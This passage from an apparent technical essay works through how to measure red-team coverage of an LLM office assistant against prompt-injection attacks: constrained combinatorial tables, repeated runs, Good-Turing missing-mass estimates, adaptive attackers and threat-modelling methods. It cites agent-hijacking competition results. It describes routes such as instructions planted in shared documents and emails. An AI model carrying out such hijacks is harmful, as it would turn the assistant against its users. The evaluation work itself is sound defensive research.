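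This is an improvement, but it still requires a list of threats, because the directions come from harmful prompts that somebody chose. When the test prompts came from other categories of harm, the average RACC score was 25% lower than when they came from the same categories. This shows that the measure responds to particular harms, as its designers intended, but it also means that tests of a new kind of harm may add little to the score, even if they expose a serious weakness. Counting pairs of directions also assumes, once again, that pairs are enough, this time for patterns that are much harder to interpret than "email" or "steal data".

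## What happens when some combinations are impossible?

The counts of 89 pairs and 216 configurations assume that every value in the office assistant's table can occur with every value of the other parameters. That is rarely true of real software, where, as NIST notes, constraints among values are common. Suppose the red team learns three facts about the assistant:

- Outsiders can't use the chat, because it requires a company login.
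- The assistant treats each email as a separate request, so an email attack always has a single turn.
- Insiders can edit shared documents only in English or another major language.

| Rule | What it forbids | Configurations removed | Configurations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 0 | 216 |
| Chat rule | outsider with chat | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 | 198 |
| Email rule | email with many turns | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 171 |
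| Document rule | insider with shared document and little training data | 3 × 2 = 6 | 165 |

Each rule concerns a different entry point, so no configuration breaks two of them, and the total number removed is the sum of the numbers each rule removes. The team still counts an insider using the chat as possible, since an insider could type at a colleague's unlocked computer.

Values can also tend to occur together, which changes how likely a configuration is but doesn't make any configuration impossible.

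### Pairs, missing parameters and triples

The chat rule and the email rule each forbid one pair, so 87 of the 89 pairs remain. Cross-consistency assessment is a method for finding such constraints.

Some parameters exist only when another parameter takes a certain value. Wu, Nie and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing*, give the example of a word processor, where the colour of an underline matters only if underlining is on. Weidinger and colleagues' random instructions also had such a parameter, the group to target, which appeared only for hate speech and stereotypes.

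Suppose the office assistant's team wanted to record whether an attack through tool output came from web search or a calendar. If they added "tool" as an ordinary parameter with two values, the original table would double to 432 configurations, and each of the 162 chat, email and document scenarios would appear twice, once with each irrelevant tool. Wu and colleagues describe avoiding this by adding an empty value, here "no tool", and requiring it whenever the parameter doesn't apply. A second rule forbids "no tool" with tool output. The table would then have 162 + 54 × 2 = 270 configurations.

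The document rule doesn't forbid any pair. Insiders can edit shared documents, but only in a major language. They can write emails in a language with little training data, and an outsider can share a document in such a language. A group that judges these three pairs one at a time will correctly approve all of them, so the cross-consistency assessment leaves 171 configurations, six of which can't occur.

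### Rules that follow from other rules

Forbidden pairs can imply further forbidden pairs that nobody wrote down. Yamada, Biere and colleagues, in *Greedy Combinatorial Test Case Generation using Unsatisfiable Cores*, give an example with two types of processor, three operating systems and three browsers. Internet Explorer runs only on Windows, Safari runs only on a Mac, and Macs don't support AMD processors. These rules directly forbid five of the 21 pairs. Together they also rule out a sixth, Safari with an AMD processor, because Safari needs a Mac.

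More generally, two values can't occur together if, for some other parameter, every value conflicts with one or both of them. If chat and email were the office assistant's only entry points, an outsider couldn't carry out an attack with many turns, because the chat rule would block one route and the email rule the other. But outsiders can also use shared documents and tool output, so the pair remains possible.

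Implied rules are hard to spot by eye in a large table. In *Exploiting Constraint Solving History to Construct Interaction Test Suites*, Cohen, Dwyer and Shi modelled part of GCC, a widely used compiler, as a table of 199 options. They found 40 constraints, which ruled out about a quarter of the roughly 4.6 × 10⁶¹ configurations, and two more constraints implied by the first 40.

### Why checking pairs isn't enough

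This is an example of constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values for a set of variables that obey a set of rules. Dechter (1992), in *From local to global consistency*, calls such a problem globally consistent if any choice of values for some of the variables can be extended to a full solution, as long as it breaks no rule among those variables. Local consistency requires this only for small groups of variables. The browser example isn't globally consistent as written, because "Safari" with "AMD" breaks none of the listed rules, but the rules allow no operating system with that pair.

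Dechter proves that checking small groups of variables is sometimes enough to guarantee global consistency. If no rule involves more than r variables and no variable has more than k values, it is enough for all groups of up to k(r − 1) + 1 variables to be consistent. For yes-or-no variables with rules about pairs, that means groups of three. The office assistant has a parameter with four values, so even if all its rules concerned pairs, the theorem would require checking groups of 4 × 1 + 1 = 5, which is the whole table.

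No set of pair rules can express the document rule. A possible configuration contains only possible pairs, so a group that judges every pair correctly will never remove a possible configuration, but it may keep impossible ones. Dechter notes that for yes-or-no variables, the configurations that pass every pair check are the closest approximation to the possible ones that pair rules can give.

Pair rules can also capture part of a larger rule. In an example from Wu and colleagues, three parameters can each be 0, 1 or 2, and their sum must be at least 3. This forbids ten of the 27 configurations. A pair check would remove the seven that contain at least two zeros, because the third parameter can only bring the sum to 2. It would keep the other three, which contain two ones and a zero, because each of their pairs also appears in an allowed configuration.

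A team could turn the document rule into a pair rule by merging attacker and entry point into one parameter. "Insider by shared document" would then be a single value that can't be combined with a language that has little training data. But, as before, merging would raise the minimum number of tests needed to cover pairs, here to at least 33. Adding helper parameters instead doesn't always work. Dechter proves that if pair rules can't exactly describe a set of yes-or-no configurations, they still can't after adding any number of yes-or-no variables.

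If someone notices the triple, it's simpler to write it as a separate rule. With only 171 configurations left, a person could read the list and cross out the six. Ritchey recommends looking at every configuration only when the table is small, and says that a typical table has between 50,000 and 5,000,000 configurations before the assessment.

### Tests that nobody can run

Two of the office assistant's 12 tests are impossible because each breaks a rule. OCA2m has an outsider in the chat, and OEH1m has an email attack with many turns.

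If a tester tries OCA2m anyway, the login page stops the attack before it reaches the assistant. If the log records only that the attack failed, the assistant will appear to have resisted it. The test's other pairs also go untested, which Wu and colleagues call the masking effect. They warn that it creates false confidence when a possible combination appears only in a test that can't run.

Dropping the two tests removes the two forbidden pairs, but it also loses ten possible ones, leaving 77 of 87 (89%). Three changes restore them:

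| Change | Pairs restored |
|---|---|
| Add OEH1s | the six pairs among outsider, email, harmful content and English |
| Add UCA2m | chat with unauthorised action, chat with another major language, and another major language with many turns |
| Change ODS3s to ODS3m | outsider with many turns |

The repaired array is UCS1m, UCA2m, ICH3s, UEA3s, OEH1s, IES2s, UDH2s, ODS3m, IDA1m, UTS1s, OTA2s and ITH3m. It covers all 87 possible pairs and satisfies all three rules. Twelve is still the minimum, because all 12 pairs of the four entry points and three aims remain possible.

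The original array satisfied the document rule only by luck, because its one test with an insider and a shared document, IDA1m, was in English. If the team had generated a new array based on the 171 configurations, the software could have chosen one of the six impossible ones, and the pairs in that configuration might have appeared in no other test.

Ruling out combinations can increase the number of tests. With three yes-or-no parameters, four tests can cover all 12 pairs of values. If the first two parameters can't both be "no", only 11 pairs remain, but covering them takes five tests. A "no" for the first parameter forces a "yes" for the second, and it has to appear with each value of the third, which takes two tests. Likewise, a "no" for the second parameter takes two more tests, and "yes" for both takes a fifth.

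Constraints also make it harder to find the smallest array. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* that, for yes-or-no parameters, finding the fewest tests that cover every pair is easy without constraints but NP-hard when some pairs are forbidden.

### How generators obey the rules

Some tools repair an array afterwards, as above, but many check the rules while they build each test. Cohen and colleagues' generator does this with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all be true at once. The conditions are the team's rules and the requirement that every parameter has exactly one value. The generator adds values to a test one at a time. If a new value belongs to a parameter that appears in a rule, the generator uses the solver to check whether the test can still be completed without breaking a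 rule. If not, it removes the value and tries the next best.

Suppose the generator has started a test with "outsider" and "many turns" and now needs an entry point. The solver rejects "chat" because of the chat rule and "email" because of the email rule. It accepts "shared document" because at least one valid test has all three values. The same check catches implied constraints, so nobody has to list them. In the browser example, the solver would reject "Safari" with "AMD" before the generator had chosen an operating system.

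This checking takes time. In an earlier version of Cohen and colleagues' method, the solver increased test generation time by more than 56% across three case studies. They then reused information from earlier checks, which cut the time to about what it would be if constraints were ignored. Yamada and colleagues save time by having the solver identify which values caused the conflict when it rejects a partial test. The generator then rules out every remaining combination that contains those values.

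According to Kacker, Kuhn and Lei in *Constraint Handling In Combinatorial Test Generation Using Forbidden Tuples*, the main alternative to a solver is to use a list of forbidden combinations. This list has to include the implied ones. *Avocado* (2020), which describes an open-source testing tool, explains that one pass through the rules isn't enough to find them because each newly derived combination can imply others.

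A generator takes its constraints as given, so it applies a mistaken constraint as strictly as a correct one. Most of the research also takes the constraints as given. Of the 129 papers that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 106 concern generating tests that satisfy constraints, and only a few concern finding the right constraints or checking them.

### When the rule is wrong

Keeping an impossible configuration in the table wastes a test and may leave a few pairs untested. Removing a possible one is worse for a red team, because the combination is dropped from both the tests and the denominator of the coverage figure. Reported coverage then rises even though more possible combinations go untested.

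Suppose the office assistant's team has added OEH1s and UCA2m but hasn't yet changed ODS3s. Its 12 tests cover 86 of the 87 possible pairs, with only "outsider" and "many turns" missing. The team removes this pair after someone argues that outsiders can't carry out a long attack, because they can't use the chat and emails have only one turn. Coverage rises to 86 of 86, or 100%, without another test. But outsiders can also carry out long attacks through shared documents and tool output, so the team has wrongly excluded 18 of its 165 possible configurations. If it had changed ODS3s to cover the pair instead, it would also have reported 100%.

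Fögen and Lichter (2019), in *Repairing Over-Constrained Models for Combinatorial Robustness Testing*, say that real models often have constraints that are too strict. They study a special case, tests that deliberately break one rule at a time to see whether a program rejects bad input. In their example, a registration form shouldn't accept the title "Mrs" with the name "John". The only other names in the model are "Jane" and "123", and another rule already forbids "123". So for ordinary tests, a rule that "Mrs" can't go with "John" has the same effect as a rule that "Mrs" requires "Jane". But the second wording also forbids "Mrs" with "123". A test with that pair can't break just one rule, because "123" always breaks the other rule too, so a combination the testers meant to try never appears.

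The wording of a rule can also cause trouble later. Wu and colleagues describe research by Tzoref-Brill and Maoz on adding values to an existing table. The office assistant's email rule could say either that email attacks must have a single turn or that they can't have many turns. These mean the same thing when there are only two lengths. If the team added a third length, "several messages over a week", the first wording would automatically exclude it for email. The second would allow it, and someone would have to consider whether it was possible.

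Other mistakes come from treating "unlikely" as "impossible", as some morphological analyses do. Wu and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which prevent a test from running, from soft ones, which apply to combinations that testers don't think are worth trying. In one method they describe, the generator avoids combinations under soft constraints where it can and puts any that remain in the last tests. A red team could do the same with far-fetched attacks, and count them in the denominator of its coverage figure even if it runs out of time to test them.

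### Checking what was left out

Ritchey requires a written reason for each exclusion, and that reason should include what would make it false. The chat rule depends on the login page, so if the team defined outsiders by where they work, the thief with the stolen password would break it. The email rule depends on how the assistant reads its inbox, and it would fail if an update let the assistant read a whole thread at once. A red team should doubt both rules because they describe how the product is supposed to work.

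Software can help with part of this review. According to Wu and colleagues, existing tools can display implied constraints for testers to inspect, and can find values that the rules make unusable. A tester who sees that "outsider" no longer occurs with "many turns" may remember the shared documents. But such tools check only the logic of the rules, so they can't detect whether the login page works.

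To find that out, the team has to attempt some of the excluded attacks. Wu and colleagues describe a method by Gargantini and others that generates tests to compare the constraints with the program. If the program accepts a combination the constraints forbid, or rejects one they allow, either the constraints or the program must be wrong. The office assistant's team could try to get into the chat as an outsider or continue an attack over several emails.

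The red team should attempt some of the configurations that each rule excludes. The three rules exclude 51 configurations, and a random sample of ten of these would miss all six that the document rule excludes about a quarter of the time. A successful attempt proves that the rule is wrong. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the rule is right, since a more skilled attacker might succeed.

The team can also report its coverage both with and without the exclusions. For the repaired array, the figures are:

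| Share of | Possible combinations only | All combinations in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 87 of 87 (100%) | 87 of 89 (98%) |
| Triples | 117 of 243 (48%) | 117 of 261 (45%) |
| Configurations | 12 of 165 (7.3%) | 12 of 216 (5.6%) |

The two columns are close because the team excluded few combinations. In the Swedish nuclear study, a team that tested all 2,154 remaining scenarios could report covering either 100% of those scenarios or about 0.2% of the original set. The lower figure would be unfair if nearly all the exclusions were correct, but it would show readers how much the 100% depends on those exclusions.

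## How much of the risk lies in the cells that were tested?

The repaired array contains 12 of the office assistant's 165 possible configurations, or 7.3%. They would also account for 7.3% of real attacks if every configuration were equally common, but the table doesn't record how common each one is.

How common each value is doesn't determine how common a combination is. Suppose 10% of attacks use a shared document and 10% use a language with little training data. If the two choices are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks use both. But attackers might always use the two together so that staff who open the document can't read the planted instructions, which would make the overlap 10%. If everyone who plants documents writes in a major language, the overlap would be zero. Any figure between 0 and 10% is also possible.

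Insiders can't edit shared documents in such a language, so the combination can occur with two attackers, three aims and two lengths. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 of the 165 configurations, and the array tests one of them. If the assistant faced 10,000 attacks a year, these counts would be the same whether the combination occurred 100 times, 1,000 times or never.

The problem grows with the number of parameters. Ten numbers give the share of every value in the table, because the last share in each list follows from the others. Specifying the probabilities of the 165 configurations takes 164. A team can calculate the 164 from the ten if it assumes the parameters are independent, but that assumption is false here because outsiders can't use the chat, however common each of those two values is.

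### Asking experts how values go together

Cross-impact analysis is one way to estimate such dependence. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews it along with other techniques from older industries. The organisers break an issue into events and ask experts how likely each event is, both on its own and given each of the others. Software then checks whether the answers are consistent, usually by simulating many random outcomes, and produces a matrix of correlations and a set of likely scenarios. The organisers can vary one estimate to see how much the results change.

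A cross-consistency assessment checks whether two values can occur together, while cross-impact analysis estimates how often they do. If the office assistant's team treated each value as an event, every expert would have to give 15 basic estimates and two for each of the 87 possible pairs, 189 in all. The second estimate for a pair checks the first. If an expert estimates that 10% of attacks use documents, 10% use a language with little training data, and half of the document attacks use such a language, then 5% of all attacks combine the two, so half of the attacks in such languages must use documents. An expert who put that last share at a fifth would have to revise at least one of the estimates.

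Koessler and Schuett warn that collecting and analysing the answers can take several months, and they found no empirical studies of the method's accuracy. They also say the simulations focus on the most likely scenarios and may neglect extreme ones, a serious drawback for a red team.

Even perfect answers about pairs of features wouldn't determine the probability of a whole configuration. If three yes-or-no features each occur in half of all attacks, and any two occur together in a quarter, all three might occur together in a quarter of attacks or in none. A small team would probably do better to ask experts about the few pairs where dependence matters most.

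### How many runs does one configuration need?

Because a language model's responses vary, one run per configuration provides little evidence. If an attack works 1% of the time, the probability that n independent runs all fail is 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5% at 299 runs, a figure Kaur also gives.

| How often the attack works | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work once | For the 12 tests | For all 165 configurations |
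|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 348 | 4,785 |
| 1% | 299 | 3,588 | 49,335 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 35,940 | 494,175 |

The 95% applies to each configuration separately. If each of the 12 tested configurations had a weakness that showed up in 1% of its runs, 3,588 runs would give the team only a 54% chance of finding all 12 weaknesses.

The runs also have to be independent. Sending the same email 299 times measures only how the assistant responds to that email. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group of similar runs and ρ is the correlation within a group. With ten runs per email and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 299 runs count as about 157 independent ones. Kaur describes this as an approximation.

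Published results don't always make clear what the developer counted. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. Users would need that number because they receive individual responses.

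### What 12 clean tests can show

Suppose the team draws 12 attacks at random from all those the assistant will face, and every one fails. If a share p of such attacks would work, the probability of all 12 failing is (1 − p)¹². This probability falls to 5% when p is about 22%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 22% of attacks would work. For n tests the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. Kaur calculates bounds of 0.57% for 520 tests and 0.14% for 2,100. This statistical form of coverage doesn't require a table.

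The bound doesn't apply to the 12-test array, because the team chose those tests by rule. Suppose nine in ten real attacks used the scammer's combination, "outsider, email, steal data, English, single turn", and always succeeded. Twelve attacks drawn at random would almost certainly include that combination. Because the array omits it, the assistant could pass all 12 tests and still fail against 90% of the attacks it meets. Kaur makes the more general point that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no upper limit on failures under another, unless some assumption links the two.

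Drawing 12 of the 165 configurations at random would restore the bound, but the bound would then apply to the share of configurations that fail (at most about 36 of the 165), not the share of attacks that succeed. To make a claim about real attacks, the team needs a sample of real attacks, which it could run in addition to the array that covers the pairs.

Those samples are hard to get. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), which examines 456 recorded runs of AI agents, gives no upper bound on the risk of a bad outcome because there is no deployment distribution to refer to and the runs are clustered by task.

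### Estimating what hasn't turned up yet

A team with a random sample of attacks can also estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of the kinds of attack not in the sample. The usual estimate, known as Good-Turing, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and largely credited Alan Turing, who had developed it while working to break the Enigma code. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

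One justification is to remove a single attack from the sample and check whether the remaining attacks include one of the same kind. They won't only if that kind appeared exactly once in the full sample. The share of attacks whose kind appeared exactly once therefore estimates how often the next attack will be of a new kind.

The algebra is short. Let kind i have probability pᵢ. The probability that n random attacks all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass after n attacks is

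Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The probability that exactly one of the n attacks is of kind i is n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once, and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is the expected missing mass after n − 1 attacks, so the estimate is on average very slightly too high. *Forking* (2026), a paper on training language models, states the same identity.

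Suppose the office assistant's owner takes a random sample of 20 real attacks from the logs and sorts them by configuration:

| Configuration | Attacks |
|---|---|
| outsider, email, steal data, English, single turn | 8 |
| outsider, email, unauthorised action, English, single turn | 4 |
| user, chat, harmful content, English, many turns | 3 |
| outsider, tool output, unauthorised action, English, single turn | 2 |
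| outsider, email, steal data, another major language, single turn | 1 |
| user, chat, harmful content, little training data, single turn | 1 |
| insider, shared document, steal data, English, single turn | 1 |

Three configurations appear only once in the log, so the estimated missing mass is 3/20, or 15%. The seven configurations in the log make up 4.2% of the 165 possible ones but an estimated 85% of attacks. The 12-test array includes none of the seven, although it covers every pair of values they contain.

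If the team tested these seven thoroughly and found that each worked at most 1% of the time, the overall success rate could still be as high as 0.85 × 1% + 15%, or about 16%, with nearly all of that uncertainty coming from attacks that aren't in the log.

An estimate from 20 attacks is also very rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz, which holds for any distribution. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N independent samples is within

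1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the true missing mass. At 95% confidence and N = 20, this comes to more than 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. It comes to 16 points for 1,000 attacks, and getting it down to five takes more than 10,000. Typical errors are likely to be smaller, because the formula has to allow for the worst possible distribution.

### A fuzzer as a naturalist

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought these methods to fuzzing, which tests a program by automatically feeding it many generated inputs. He compares fuzzing to a survey of insects in a rainforest. Each input is an individual insect, and its path through the program's code is its species.

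Böhme's main example is a week of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. No input crashed it. That alone would have given a tester little basis for deciding when to stop, so Böhme added counts of rare paths to the fuzzer's display.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated probability that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
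| Estimated share of all paths found | 78% | 98% |

After 12 hours, an estimated 22% of the paths had not been found, but together they accounted for only about seven in every million inputs. A tester who looked only at the share of paths would have thought testing was far from finished.

The number of missing paths was also much harder to estimate than their probability. At 12 hours, the formula Böhme used implied about 1,430 undiscovered paths. The lower estimate of the total after a week implied that only about 460 had been missing at 12 hours. Very rare paths can be numerous without affecting the probability much, so a small sample gives little information about how many there are.

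Böhme tested the estimates on six programs over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing and found them reasonably accurate, with accuracy improving as the number of inputs grew. Since a crash counts as part of an input's species, the chance of a new path is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a first crash. That argument doesn't directly apply to the office assistant, where a configuration that has failed 20 times may work on the 21st.

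Böhme adds in *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) that the estimate covers only failures that the fuzzer can trigger and the tester's tools can recognise. He describes a security company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company told him that the decision to stop was based mostly on experience.

### How many examples are enough?

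Seeing a kind of event once may not be enough to know how a system handles it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore define a broader measure with a threshold τ:

B(τ) = the total probability of all states with fewer than τ examples in the sample

When τ = 1, this is the missing mass. A red team could set τ to 299 and ask what share of real attacks falls in configurations it has run fewer than 299 times.

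The measure was applied to two datasets from wearable sensors that recognise activities such as walking or falling, one with 1,674 short recordings and the other with 1,533. It was also applied to records of 275 hospital admissions, sorted by the start of the main diagnosis code. In the first sensor dataset and the hospital records, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples.

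These figures depend heavily on how finely the researchers divided the states. In the second sensor dataset, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the activity raised the number of observed states from 14 to 78, and the blind-spot mass also rose. To get the 95% for the first sensor dataset, they divided the states even more finely. A coarser set of diagnoses or movements would have given a different number, so it seems doubtful that the match between sensors and hospitals is a sign, as Pal and colleagues believe, that such blind spots are a general feature of machine learning.

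The abstract also describes the measure as a Good-Turing estimate, but the results use each state's share of the sample as its probability, which gives every unseen state a probability of zero. For the office assistant's log, that method would put the missing mass at 0% instead of 15%. The 95% is therefore the share of the sample that falls in thinly sampled states, which is useful to know but doesn't measure what the sample missed.

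### Has anyone tried this on a language model?

A search in October 2026 found no red team that had published a Good-Turing estimate for its attacks on a language model, though several researchers have used the method on related questions. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use the share of facts that appear once in the training data to set a lower limit on how often certain models make facts up. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems a model knows but hasn't yet mentioned. The researchers tested this by hiding part of the answers and predicting how many new theorems that part contained, and their predictions closely matched the true counts.

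Samples can be far smaller. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes asking a model the same question about oil producers 15 times and estimating that five more answers would add about one new meaning.

The closest thing in red-teaming is a curve in *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which shows how many combinations of nine risks and 12 strategies an automated attacker reaches as it generates more samples. Within the first 500 successful attacks, it had reached more than 95 of the 108 combinations in one setting and more than 65 in the other, and the number was still rising. Counting the combinations reached only once would allow an estimate of how much remained, but only for that attacker's own output.

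A team would also have to decide when two attacks are of the same kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the estimate to language-model output and notes that treating paraphrases as separate kinds inflates the number of kinds seen once. If the office assistant's team treated every differently worded email as its own kind, nearly all kinds would appear once, and the estimated missing mass would be close to 100%.

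### Attackers choose

All of these estimates describe attacks drawn at random from some distribution, but an attacker can pick whichever attack works. Suppose one of the office assistant's 165 configurations always succeeds and the others never do. An attacker who picks configurations at random succeeds 0.6% of the time, which is the correct average. But one who tries them in turn, in random order, finds the weak one after 83 attempts on average and then succeeds every time by reusing it, so the low average gives the owner almost no protection.

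The same is true inside a single configuration. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 299 tries, whoever is trying. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, the US AI Safety Institute found that repeating attacks on an AI agent raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%. In a later public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that at least one attack succeeded against each model.

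Attackers also respond to defences. If the office assistant's owner blocked the scammer's emails, the scammer might move to shared documents, and the 20 logged attacks would no longer be a guide to later ones. Böhme accordingly limits his estimate to the chance of a new discovery by an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's.

A red team that learns as it goes also violates the sampling assumption. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that works through ten tasks, carries lessons from one attempt to the next and chooses which task to attack. Its hundredth attempt depends on the first 99, so the attempts aren't independent draws. In *CART* (2026), another adaptive system put most of its tests into two categories that kept producing useful variants, while the category with the highest failure rate received fewer. The overall failure rate from such a search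 depends on how the system distributed its tests.

Adaptive search can also make the missing mass look too small. *AutoPI* cites several automated attackers that settled on a few strategies, including one attacker that took about 80% of its examples from two of its seven strategies. If an attacker made a thousand attempts in three of the office assistant's configurations, with hundreds in each, no configuration would appear exactly once. The estimated missing mass would then be zero, even though 162 configurations were untried.

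Even Böhme's fuzzer, which favours inputs that have already reached new code, caused this problem. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, it had reached 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%.

Kaur's solution is to count a whole adaptive campaign as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. One trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If each prompt in a fixed set had a 0.1% chance of working on the unsafe model and a 0.05% chance on the acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign would succeed against acceptable models 85% of the time instead of 10%,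 its failure would cut the odds by only a third.

These rates are illustrative. A laboratory can measure the first one only by running the campaign against a model known to have the weakness, and Kaur says almost no laboratories report the result.

### When a probability still helps

Probability claims work much better when nobody is looking for the weakness. An employee who asks the office assistant to tidy a calendar isn't trying to make it cancel meetings, and next month's requests will probably resemble last month's. The owner can randomly sample these requests, check what the assistant did and bound the rate of accidents. The five-parameter table describes only attacks, so the team would need a separate list of ordinary requests to estimate the missing mass. Probability claims may also work for crude mass attacks, because a scammer who sends the same email to thousands of companies isn't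 adapting to any one company's assistant.

The main difficulty in these cases is scale, because a failure too rare to appear in a thousand tests can happen daily in a product with millions of users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from small samples. They calculate the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer, rather than just recording whether it did. Many prompts that seem harmless have a small chance of producing one. The researchers convert the ten highest probabilities in the sample to a scale on which they should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, then extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

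Tests of this method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a system look safer than it is.

Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that people who misuse the model don't adapt to its answers. For the office assistant, these assumptions are reasonable for the employee with the calendar but not for a thief who has read its security policy.

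## What if a threat is missing from the table?

Every coverage figure is measured against the existing table. Even when estimating the missing mass, the team sorts attacks by the parameters it already has. If someone hid an instruction in a picture attached to an email, the office assistant's team would log it as "outsider, email, steal data, English, single turn" and would not count it as new.

A table can omit a threat because it lacks a whole parameter, such as the medium of the attack, or because a parameter lacks a value, such as an entry point nobody thought of. A value can also be so broad that it groups together attacks that work differently, so testing one gives little information about the rest.

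### The same tests, a lower percentage

Suppose the office assistant's team has run its repaired array in plain text and reports that the 12 tests cover all 87 possible pairs. Someone then points out that the assistant can also read images and listen to audio, so the team adds the medium as a sixth parameter. This adds 45 possible pairs, raising the total from 87 to 132.

The 12 tests cover the same 87 pairs as before. They also cover the 15 pairs that combine text with an old value, because every old value appears in at least one test. That makes 102 of 132 pairs, so coverage drops from 100% to 77% although neither the tests nor the assistant changed.

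The team might instead have missed an entry point. Baek and colleagues list memory among the parts of an agent that attacks affect, and the office assistant might keep notes between conversations. Adding "memory" as a fifth entry point creates 11 new pairs, one for each of the three attackers, three aims, three languages and two lengths.

The value "harmful content" may be too broad, since it includes both dangerous instructions and abuse aimed at a colleague. If the four tests with this aim all asked for dangerous instructions, splitting the value in two would add 12 pairs that no test covers.

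| Correction | Pairs in the table | Possible pairs | Covered by the same 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 87 | 87 (100%) |
| Add the medium | 134 | 132 | 102 (77%) |
| Add "memory" as an entry point | 100 | 98 | 87 (89%) |
| Split "harmful content" in two | 101 | 99 | 87 (88%) |

The missing parameter lowers the percentage most, but it may take the fewest extra tests to fix. Adding the medium leaves the minimum at 12 tests, while a fifth entry point raises it to 15 (five entry points × three aims) and a fourth aim raises it to 16.

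Ritchey's "none of the above" can remind a team that a list of values is incomplete, but the table has no such entry for a missing parameter. Testers may suspect a missing parameter when two attacks in the same configuration keep giving different results, for example because one uses an image. An overly broad value or the randomness of a language model can produce the same pattern, so the team should repeat both attacks before changing the table.

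### Where the list comes from

A team that simply asks its members for threats will get the ones they remember. It can search more systematically by starting from a diagram of the system, the way the system's parts control each other, or a general taxonomy of hazards.

Software teams have long looked for threats by drawing how data flows through a system and going through the drawing with STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of threat, such as tampering and denial of service. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, offers a counterpart for language models. The team finds each part of the diagram that contains a language model and considers eight problems:

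- prompt injection
- hallucination, or false output
- anthropomorphization, or treating the model as a person
- answers that nobody can explain
- faulty or poisoned training data
- over-reliance on the model
- missing security engineering
- biases

Several of these threats need no attacker. For example, an employee of the office assistant's company might forward a false summary to a client. This involves both hallucination and over-reliance, but none of the table's 165 possible configurations describes it.

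Shostack intends the eight as "prompts, rather than categories", because a specific threat may not fit neatly under any of them. Ritchey and Johansen, by contrast, want values that overlap as little as possible, which makes configurations countable. Shostack's looser list may help people think of more threats, but it provides no total for calculating coverage. It also deliberately leaves out threats to people who train language models.

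A diagram only helps with what somebody has drawn. Shostack recalls a student on a training course who called a diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, which the course had already explained the need for. These are the lines where data passes between parts of a system with different levels of trust. A team using a diagram like this could answer every question about every part and still overlook the boundary between the office assistant and an outsider's email.

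STPA-Sec works backwards from the losses the owner wants to prevent. The team lists the hazards that could lead to each loss, then the unsafe control actions (such as a wrong command or a missing alert) that could lead to each hazard, and finally the attacks that could cause those actions. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame at Carnegie Mellon University about drones that guard a military base under one human operator. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks, while the attackers, who lacked full knowledge of the system, used a modified version to plan them.

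Both teams named the same four losses: injury or death, damaged equipment, failure to defend the base, and leaked information. They also named mostly the same hazards, although the defenders missed the possibility of a drone becoming uncontrollable. But the defenders had anticipated only ten of the 21 attacks that the attackers proposed. Ten of the 21 at least partly succeeded. In one successful attack, decoys drew a drone off its route because its designers had programmed it to investigate anything ambiguous.

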